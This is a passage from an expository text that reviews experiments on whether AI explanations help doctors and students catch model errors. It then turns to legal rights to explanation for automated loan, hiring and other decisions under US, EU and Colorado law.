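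## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

A doctor can check a model's argument whether or not it is faithful, but checking protects her patient only if she notices when the answer is wrong. To measure how often people notice, researchers give them a model that makes mistakes, vary what they see alongside its answers, and count how many right answers they accept and how many wrong ones they correct.

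### Visual puzzles and logic problems

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of problem. Each visual puzzle is a grid of nine panels with one missing. The panels follow a rule, such as one more triangle in each panel, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. The verbal problems, taken from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, are about the logic of a short passage.

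The participants were students with a background in science or engineering, who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. Each participant solved ten problems of one kind, and all 20 people in a group got the same sort of help. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

On the puzzles, students without AI got 24.6% right. One group saw only the AI's answer, and three others saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heatmap, or the model's probability for each option. These four groups got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences among them could easily be chance. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not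 improve their accuracy.

On the logic problems, students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also read an explanation by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5%. Students given explanations by human experts got 55.5%, and those given probabilities got 47.0%.

Several things besides the type of problem could explain this contrast. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the explanations for the puzzles, and for some puzzles the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were. No group tried the logic problems without AI. The groups were small, and everyone who did the logic problems saw the same four wrong answers, so the evidence about catching errors comes from only four questions.

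The experiment also doesn't compare recognition with reasoning. The puzzles use pictures, but solving one is a reasoning task because it requires working out a rule that people can state.

### How accurate a person and a model are together

Three numbers determine how well someone does with an AI's help. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that she accepts, and e her error recovery, which is the share of its wrong answers that she rejects and replaces with the right one. Then

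joint accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·e

For the logic problems with ChatGPT-5's explanations, this is 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725.

The person does better than the AI alone if this is greater than a, which rearranges to

e / (1 − r) > a / (1 − a)

For the explained logic problems, the left side is 0.475 / 0.108, or about 4.4. If r and e stayed the same, students would therefore be more accurate than the AI alone until the AI's accuracy reached about 81%. The last column of the table gives this break-even point for each group whose rates Cohen and colleagues report.

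| Problem and help | Right answers accepted (r) | Wrong answers corrected (e) | Joint accuracy | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 51% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 61% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 42% |
| Logic, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 53% |
| Logic, ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 81% |
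| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 44% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy on the logic problems by 24 percentage points compared with the answer alone. By the formula, 16 of those points (0.6 × (0.892 − 0.625)) came from students accepting more right answers, and only 8 came from their correcting more wrong ones. Even with these explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

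The 81% figure is a rough guide, because the rates would probably change with a better AI. A better AI makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones would be harder to catch, and people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one. Both effects would lower e. But people might also accept more of the AI's right answers, which would raise r. If r rose to 97%, the break-even point would be 87% if e fell to 20%, and 77% if e fell to 10%.

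The formula also supports the earlier point that overruling a very accurate model is risky. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a doctor accepts 89.2% of its right answers, she would be right in only 89.7% of cases even if she corrected all its mistakes.

### Radiologists and written reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed the diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, a much older model than today's best. One of these groups saw only a diagnosis, another saw five ranked possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third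 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Bare diagnosis | Differential | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right advice followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the table depend on whether the text that came with the diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from written reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

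Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with a differential diagnosis, but not when it is compared with a diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% without it. As on the logic problems, the reasoning was mostly associated with accepting more right answers.

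GPT-4 also got one more case in 20 right, a difference of five points, when it wrote out its reasoning. Radiologists followed right advice about nine times in ten, so that case could explain up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points if they would otherwise have got it wrong. To separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the extra right answer, the researchers ran a regression that controlled for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the reasoning still had an advantage. But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this excludes the cases in which the AI's support made more of a difference.

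The differential did surprisingly badly, given that doctors normally set out a diagnosis this way. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases. In three of these, the correct diagnosis was further down the list, but radiologists usually chose the first. The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. This could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list, but not why they passed over the correct one when it was.

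GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the radiologist groups, though, like MAI-DxO, it worked from prepared cases. Even with written reasoning, doctors working with the model were no more accurate than the model alone.

### Doctors who read the sources

A model can also cite sources for a doctor to read. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to what it found. They tested it with 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own answers.

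Over the 736 responses, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, the outcome depended on whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: she switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
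| CORA wrong, physician right at first: she kept her answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in the 15 cases where a physician gave up a correct answer, apparently because a source seemed to support a wrong one. This mistake is easy to make when, for example, a guideline recommends a treatment for a different form of rosacea from the one the patient has.

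But deferring to CORA was usually the right decision. When a source seemed supportive, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements, while the physicians ended up with the right answer in 101. When no source seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 of 75, and the physicians ended up right in 40. In both situations, they would have done better by always taking CORA's answer. When no source seemed supportive, they resisted 92% of CORA's wrong answers but also rejected two-thirds of its right ones.

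It isn't clear how much the sources changed anyone's mind. Every physician saw them, so there was no comparison group without sources. A physician who already doubted her answer may also have been quicker to judge a source supportive. The researchers also required physicians to assess every source. In ordinary use, few people look closely at the evidence behind an answer, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

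### Heatmaps and other pictures of what mattered

Heatmaps have mostly done worse than written reasons. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, including trainees, judged from MRI scans whether a brain tumour was a glioblastoma (the most aggressive grade) or a lower-grade glioma. They read 25 scans, first alone, then with an AI model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap.

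The surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the heatmap. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The model was 88.0% accurate, and the surgeons improved mainly by changing their answers to match the model's.

The researchers had tested 16 ways of making heatmaps and chosen the one that best reflected how the model reached its predictions, so a lack of faithfulness is probably not the main reason it didn't help. They think it didn't help because a heatmap marks regions but doesn't identify any clinical feature or show why it matters. A surgeon who sees colour over a tumour already knows the tumour matters. In two of the published examples, surgeons gave the heatmap for a correct prediction an average of 3.1 out of 10 and the heatmap for a wrong one 6.7. If they had judged these predictions by how sensible the heatmaps looked, they would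 have rejected the correct one and accepted the wrong one.

This study was unlikely to find an improvement in error recovery, because the model was wrong on only 3 of the 25 scans. An older trial by Jabbour and colleagues deliberately used a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, they gave clinicians in 13 American states descriptions of nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

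Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4%. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations didn't reduce the harm. A clinician who understood how the model was biased could have ignored it, so this was a fair test of whether those explanations help clinicians recognize a bad model. The explanations failed that test, though newer methods might do better.

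In some studies, showing people which facts influenced the AI's advice made them more likely to accept its mistakes. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) tested AI advice on whether to refer eye patients to a specialist. Participants agreed with wrong advice 77% of the time without an explanation and 92% of the time when they saw how much each patient feature had counted toward it. Each group of five cases contained only one wrong recommendation, so this result too depends on very few errors.

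There are also positive results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) included an experiment in which 61 radiologists used a chest X-ray model without explanations and 52 used one with heatmaps. The heatmap group averaged 15.4 years of experience, compared with 11.9 for the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the extra experience might have helped the heatmap group.

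Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). They found that heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a model, but the effect on their decisions was less clear. Explanations that show similar past cases or name a medical concept looked more promising, though they describe the evidence as fragile. Similar cases may help because a radiologist can compare a scan with one whose biopsy result she knows.

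### What it costs to check an answer

An explanation doesn't usually contain new facts about the case. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation calculated from the facts of a case and the model's answer is therefore useless to a perfect reasoner. Such a reasoner already knows how every fact bears on the decision, so

best result with facts, answer and explanation = best result with facts and answer

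Doctors aren't perfect reasoners, so an explanation can help them connect facts they already have, as in the scurvy case, but it may not. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, and the meta-analysis found no significant improvement from them.

One hypothesis about when explanations do help is that they have to make the answer cheaper to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong answers aren't simply gullible. They weigh the effort of checking against the chance of being wrong. In a simple version of this idea, suppose you think the AI is wrong with probability p, catching a mistake is worth b to you, and checking costs c in effort. If a check always reveals the right answer, it is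 worth making when

p·b > c

In the experiment with logic problems, a correct answer earned 10 shekels and the AI was wrong 40% of the time, so a student who knew this should have been willing to spend up to 4 shekels' worth of effort on checking its answer. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the limit would be half a shekel. An explanation helps by reducing the effort needed to check, so it doesn't help if following it takes as much effort as solving the problem.

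Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the hypothesis with mazes. People had to say which of four exits a path led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who were shown the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Following a coloured line and noticing that it crosses a wall takes much less time than solving a maze of that size.

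The researchers then gave other people the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". This was tedious to follow, and people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. When the drawn path changed colour after crossing a wall, or stopped there, people accepted even fewer wrong answers than with the original drawing. They also accepted fewer when a correct answer paid more, as the hypothesis predicts.

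*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar claim about the whole field. It classifies 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The explanation allowed verification in only five tasks, and people with the AI outperformed both in all five. They also did so in three other tasks, but in those they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were published, so someone less sympathetic to their claim might have classified a few differently.

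On their view, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, though they mean this only for deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

### Which results fit

The hypothesis fits well with the contrast Cohen and colleagues found. Suppose an explanation of a logic problem argues that everyone who passed had studied, that Ana studied, and that Ana therefore passed. A student can see that the last step fails without solving the problem herself. A paragraph about triangles in nine panels is more like the written maze directions, because the student has to match each sentence to the picture.

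It is less clear why ChatGPT-5's explanations did so much better than the experts'. The experts' explanations came from an earlier study of LSAT problems, and Fok and Weld had classed them as not allowing verification, which fits the modest 55.5%. But ChatGPT-5's explanations covered the same problems, so whether people can check an answer must depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task.

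The heatmaps fit this pattern too. A neurosurgeon has to examine the scan to check a tumour's grade, and a coloured patch over the tumour doesn't save her any of that work.

It is harder to explain why the radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected no more wrong diagnoses than those who didn't see it. If the reasoning had made the diagnoses easier to check, they should have rejected more. One possible reason is that the argument for a wrong diagnosis may have no visible fault, whereas a wrong path through a maze always crosses a wall. Another is that the decisive step was often a description of the scan, which the radiologist could check only by reading the scan again.

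An explanation can help people check an AI's answer faster but make them miss more errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were right. Some had only the document, some also had the passages most relevant to the question, and some had an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made people faster without making them less accurate overall. But people with the explanation trusted the AI more, relied on it more and missed more of its errors, while people with the passages relied on it less.

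The study suggests that this is because the passages only provided information, while the explanation also recommended a decision. Someone who reads a passage still has to decide whether it supports the answer, but someone given an explanation can accept its recommendation without looking at the document, which takes less effort than checking.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on an AI more when it explained its predictions, and that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. Participants' accuracy barely changed. They also took much longer with the most persuasive explanations, but the extra time didn't help them catch errors.

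A more demanding explanation can also work better. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people a language model's reasons as either text or a diagram with lines connecting each premise to what it supported. On verbal problems, people with the diagram were better at trusting the AI when it was right and distrusting it when it was wrong, particularly on hard questions, though they found the diagram more demanding. On visual problems, the diagram made them worse at this. The verbal result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which less effort always means better checking, though the diagram may have felt demanding because it got people to check.

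The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. An explanation helps people catch errors if following it is easier than solving the problem and would reveal a wrong answer. A highlighted path meets both conditions, as do some written arguments about logic. An argument for a diagnosis meets them only when the doctor can check its important claims.

### Liking an explanation and using it well

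Developers can't find out whether an explanation meets these conditions by asking users whether they like it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people preferred text for verbal problems and diagrams for visual ones, but in both cases the other format served them better.

*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) found a similar mismatch when people judged whether software had lined up two medical images correctly. They were right 54.7% of the time on their own, 71% with an AI and 68% with an AI that gave explanations, but they rated the version with explanations higher for trust and helpfulness. On the LSAT problems, however, the explanations that students rated highest also helped them most.

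*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring whether a justification helps people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Mayne and colleagues instead tested whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's next answer. A doctor might learn from an explanation exactly how a model will treat similar patients and still not know whether the model is right about this one.

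When no explanation makes an answer easy to check, the model's confidence may be more useful. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule on the visual puzzles that used the AI's answer when its most likely option led the next by a large enough margin, and the student's answer otherwise. The rule would have achieved 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. This was calculated afterwards from those students' answers, so the rule still needs a proper trial. It might not work on the logic problems, where ChatGPT-5 was often very confident in its wrong answers and students had to read the argument to catch a mistake.

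## What people subject to a decision are owed

Most experiments on explanations test the person using the model, such as a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. A woman refused a loan is in a different position because the bank has already acted on the model's answer. An explanation that helps the bank's staff catch mistakes may never reach her. If the model is nearly always right, it isn't obvious that the bank owes her reasons.

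### Reasons from a very accurate system

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 100 of whom would have repaid. It can truthfully tell each of the 10,000 that its decision was probably right, but that doesn't help the 100 find out that they were wrongly refused. If the lender instead tells a woman that it refused her because of an unpaid debt of 4,000 euros, and the debt belongs to someone with the same name, she can quickly prove the mistake. She knows things about her own case that the lender doesn't, so giving her reasons can uncover errors that more testing would miss.

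People refused a loan may need an explanation even if the model never makes a mistake about who will repay. A woman it refuses may want to apply again next year, and she needs to know whether to pay off a credit card or stay longer in her job. She may also object to the rule. If the model relies partly on where she lives, she can argue that a bank shouldn't hold her neighbourhood against her, even if the prediction is correct.

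In hiring, the result also depends on who else applies. An employer that interviews 10 of 87 applicants could tell the person in 11th place that she needed a slightly higher score, but that score might not be enough against next month's applicants. She would learn more from hearing what standard the employer applied and what it thinks her record shows. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of comments filed on new rules in Colorado. An applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she is told that it recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, she can check the record or argue that an earlier job should count.

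The case for giving reasons is stronger in parole, because a prisoner can't apply to another parole board. In 2016 a New York board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an excellent record of rehabilitation, after a program called COMPAS rated him high-risk. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that he had found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate his score. But the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he couldn't show how much the mistake had affected the result. Even with a perfect forecast, a board has to decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison, and whether to hold facts against him that he can't change, such as his age at first arrest.

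### Whether the decision or the machine needs explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether a machine made it. He agrees that a refused loan calls for an explanation. He also expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would be a mistake to conclude from the first case that children must be able to explain everything they do, and he thinks companies and governments make the same mistake when they adopt a general principle that AI must be explainable.

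One of Robbins's examples of a decision that needs no explanation is a bank's software locking a credit card after a suspicious payment. The customer can unlock it by confirming she made the payment. Another is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks this software can't do harm, since at worst it misses a case the operator would have missed anyway. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might stop listening for cardiac arrest themselves if the software stays silent. Someone has to test how operators behave before calling the software harmless.

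Still, he seems right that the explanation requirement should depend on the decision being made. A bank could use similar neural networks to lock cards and to refuse mortgages, but it would owe customers much more explanation for a refused mortgage than for a locked card.

The next step of Robbins's argument is more doubtful. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, and the reason given is that he is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood. The reviewer should throw out that decision. If the model approves a loan and the reason given is a low ratio of debt to savings, she should accept the explanation. She can tell these cases apart only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. Robbins calls this a catch-22 because, he argues, a bank that knows the acceptable considerations can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

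A bank can know which facts should count without knowing how much each should count. Suppose it approves five considerations (income, debt, savings, rent and repayment history) and divides each into four bands. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and no loan officer knows from experience how often people with each combination default. A program could learn from past loans how many points to give each band. The resulting 20 numbers would fit on one page, and anyone could use them to add up an applicant's score. This is machine learning, and it uses only considerations the bank approved in advance, so the catch doesn't rule out machine learning as such. It does count against opaque models, which are Robbins's main target.

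People can also recognise a good reason they had not listed in advance. In another of Robbins's examples, a police officer tells a judge that a prisoner is high-risk because she threatened, while in custody, to do much more harm once released. The judge can see that the threat matters even without having thought of it as a criterion before. Robbins allows that a model's explanation might reveal a new sign of disease, but he counts this as a contribution to research, not a justification of the decision. The officer's explanation seems both to give the judge a new criterion and to justify the decision.

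Restricting an opaque model to approved facts doesn't make it safe, because it could still infer someone's race fairly accurately from a combination of acceptable facts, such as rent and savings.

### Planning and contesting

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has given one of the best-known arguments for a right to explanation. She bases it on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which is roughly a person's ability to represent her own interests to the institutions that make decisions about her and to pursue her goals within them. People can use this ability both before and after a decision. A woman who knows that a bank requires two years in the same job can put off changing jobs until she has her mortgage. If the bank refuses her for having too little time in her job, she can reply that she has been there for three years. She can do neither if she doesn't know the rule. Vredenburgh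 thinks people also need normative reasons, meaning what is supposed to justify the rule.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations help people plan, check fairness and detect wider social harm. But a right to explanation also requires that these benefits justify the burden of providing explanations, and Taylor doubts that they do.

On Taylor's account, a useful explanation identifies something that made a difference to the decision, at the right level of detail. Suppose a bank turns down a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Knowing this might be enough for her to plan her next application, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she would need to know why loan history counts. It might show that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might only correlate with wealth.

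Taylor's first doubt is whether complex systems can provide such explanations, but this seems too pessimistic for a single loan. The bank can rerun the model with a higher income or a smaller debt and see whether the decision changes, without understanding the network. The harder problem is that many changes might reverse the decision, and some would be useless to the applicant. For example, she can't act on being told that she would have got the loan if she were ten years older.

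Taylor also thinks it makes little sense to ask an automated system for its reasons, much as it makes no sense to ask a cloud why it rained on you. That may be right about the system, but the people at a bank who chose what its model should predict and how much risk to accept can defend those choices. Companies usually keep such reasons to themselves, as Taylor points out when considering this reply, but the law could require companies to disclose them.

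A modest version of the right to an explanation is clearly not too great a burden. American lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s, including when a person made the decision. Some of what Vredenburgh wants would be new, though, and Taylor argues that taking the right seriously would mean scrutinising banks, hospitals and governments far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised actuaries or bank managers.

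Taylor's alternative is to judge automated decisions by their outcomes. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, many British students received calculated grades in place of exam results. The calculation factored in each school's expected performance, and students at underperforming schools got lower grades. Anyone could see this pattern by comparing schools, without inspecting the algorithm, and the public outcry was enormous. Outcomes are probably the best evidence of that kind of unfairness. But a strong student at a weak school also needs to know that her school's record lowered her grade, so that she has grounds to appeal. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives.

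### When giving reasons does little good

Some people won't be able to use the reasons they get. Robbins notes that an applicant who hears that her debt-to-income ratio was too high usually can't tell whether a ratio like hers justifies a refusal, because that takes knowledge of lending. He concludes that explanations meant to keep people in control of AI should go to the lender's staff, though he allows that applicants may need them for other purposes, such as correcting mistakes. This is a reasonable division of labour, since the applicant can check whether the debt is hers and leave an expert to judge whether a debt of that size should matter.

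Businesses worry more that people will game their models. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to a proposal that companies disclose people's scores, partly because someone could use the scores to work out how a model operates. This worry is realistic for simple models. If a score is a weighted sum of ten facts about an applicant plus a constant, someone could calculate the ten weights and the constant from the exact facts and scores of 11 suitably different applicants. Copying a neural network would take far more data.

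Gaming a lending rule is harmless when the only way to do it is to become a better borrower, as when a bank says that large debts count against applicants and they pay off their debts. But if applicants learn that opening an unused account adds points, they can raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. This gives banks a reason to withhold some details, and a stronger reason not to rely on signals that are so easy to fake.

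Giving reasons can also make a bad decision rule look respectable. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft disclosure rules in August. In one example, an employer rejects an applicant after inferring her socioeconomic status from her job history and where she lives, and satisfies the disclosure rule by telling her so. The draft states that its examples don't imply that using such information is appropriate or legal, but the applicant won't see this warning. She might easily take an official-looking letter to mean that employers may turn people down for seeming poor. But without the letter, she would never have known there was anything to complain about.

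### What the law requires

The laws on these decisions differ in whether they are in force and in what they require.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| US federal credit rules | In force | The main reasons for a refusal |
| EU data protection law | In force | An understandable account of how the system used her data |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Probably in force since August 2026, but open to dispute | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
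| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Starts 1 January 2027 | The AI's role and, under the draft rules, the main reasons |

None of them requires a company to hand over a model's weights or to defend its standards to the person it refuses.

### The reasons American lenders must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score. It must give the actual principal reasons for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with her credit. The official commentary gives the age of a car as an example of such a reason.

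For lenders that score applications with points, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 108, and people at or slightly above it average 30 points for income, 25 for debt, 20 for time in their job and 35 for repayment history. An applicant gets 28, 10, 19 and 22, for a total of 79. She falls furthest short on debt (15 points) and repayment history (13 points), so the lender reports those two as its reasons. These reasons are easy to identify because each fact has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of a debt may depend on everything else in the application, and methods such as LIME and SHAP can give different answers about which facts mattered most.

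The federal rules therefore require a lender to name the factors that actually lowered the applicant's score, but not to explain why those factors count or what the applicant could change. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. That duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the Bureau's guidance.

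### A phone contract in Austria

The EU's main ruling on the subject concerned a phone contract worth 10 euros a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian phone company refused a woman the contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her creditworthiness as insufficient. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian courts asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what that phrase means.

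On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The law blog datenschutz notizen quotes the passage requiring the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

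This comes closer to an account of the system's internals than the American rules do, since it concerns how the system used her data, but it is meant for an ordinary reader. The words "actually applied" mean that the agency can't just give a plausible story about how credit scores usually work. The agency doesn't have to show that its principles are good ones.

A company could still give a false account that sounds right, and the accuracy of the information was one of the issues in the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can compare the company's account with the real procedure even if the person never can.

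The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the score. But if the employee really weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may have to rely on another law.

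### Article 86 and the changed European dates

Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, a person can get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including, as the trade association Leaseurope notes, assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

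People subject to a decision are owed mainly the institution's reasons for it. A bank might explain that a model estimated the applicant's risk, that an employee reviewed the estimate, and that the bank refused the application because of the estimate and the applicant's existing debts. It is unclear whether the bank must also explain why the model estimated the risk as it did. If it doesn't have to, an applicant could learn that the main factor in the decision was a score of 38 but not why the model gave that score.

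It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU then adopted amendments called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Act's general starting date didn't change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes how the original proposal postponed Chapter III, which contains the duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 isn't in that chapter, so the right has probably applied since August. But the rule that makes a system high-risk is in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027.

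### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never implemented it (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers areas such as lending, jobs, housing, insurance and health care. If automated technology materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not default to the system's output. A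 lender can use its federal credit notice if it also contains what Colorado requires.

The law doesn't explicitly require reasons, but the attorney general's August draft rules do. Companies would have to state the principal reasons accurately and specifically, and would break the law if they couldn't. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) warned employers that they won't be able to use a vendor's tool for employment decisions in Colorado if the vendor can't supply the principal reasons behind an individual output. This requirement is close to Robbins's advice, but it would still allow an opaque model if someone could extract accurate reasons from it. The attorney general issued a revised draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January.

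The examples in the August draft vary a lot in usefulness. In one, an organisation refuses a grant towards the costs of buying a home and explains that the applicant's income is above the $75,000 limit. She knows the standard and can check her income against it. In another, a school offers to cover half of a student's tuition and cites her income, bank statements and grades. She can't tell whether her family earns too much or her grades are too low, so she has little to contest or use for planning. In a comment, Thornhill asks for reasons specific to the decision so that people can plan and can contest the outcome.

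California's rules, which start on the same day, focus more on how a system works internally. Zweifel-Keegan reports that people can ask how a system processed their information to generate an output, including the parameters. But the rules apply only when the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, so a company can avoid them by having a competent person review each output and make the decision.

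### When software matches a face

A face match is harder to dispute than a decision about a loan or a job, which involves facts that a person can challenge one by one. Police take a still from a security camera, and a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers. The software compares this list with those for faces in a database and returns the closest matches.

If facial recognition software matches a man's photo to a thief in a video, an explanation of the match would do little for him. A heatmap might show that the software relied on his eyes and the bridge of his nose. But the thief may have very similar eyes, and knowing which features the software used wouldn't help the man refute the match. He needs someone to find out whether he is the person in the video.

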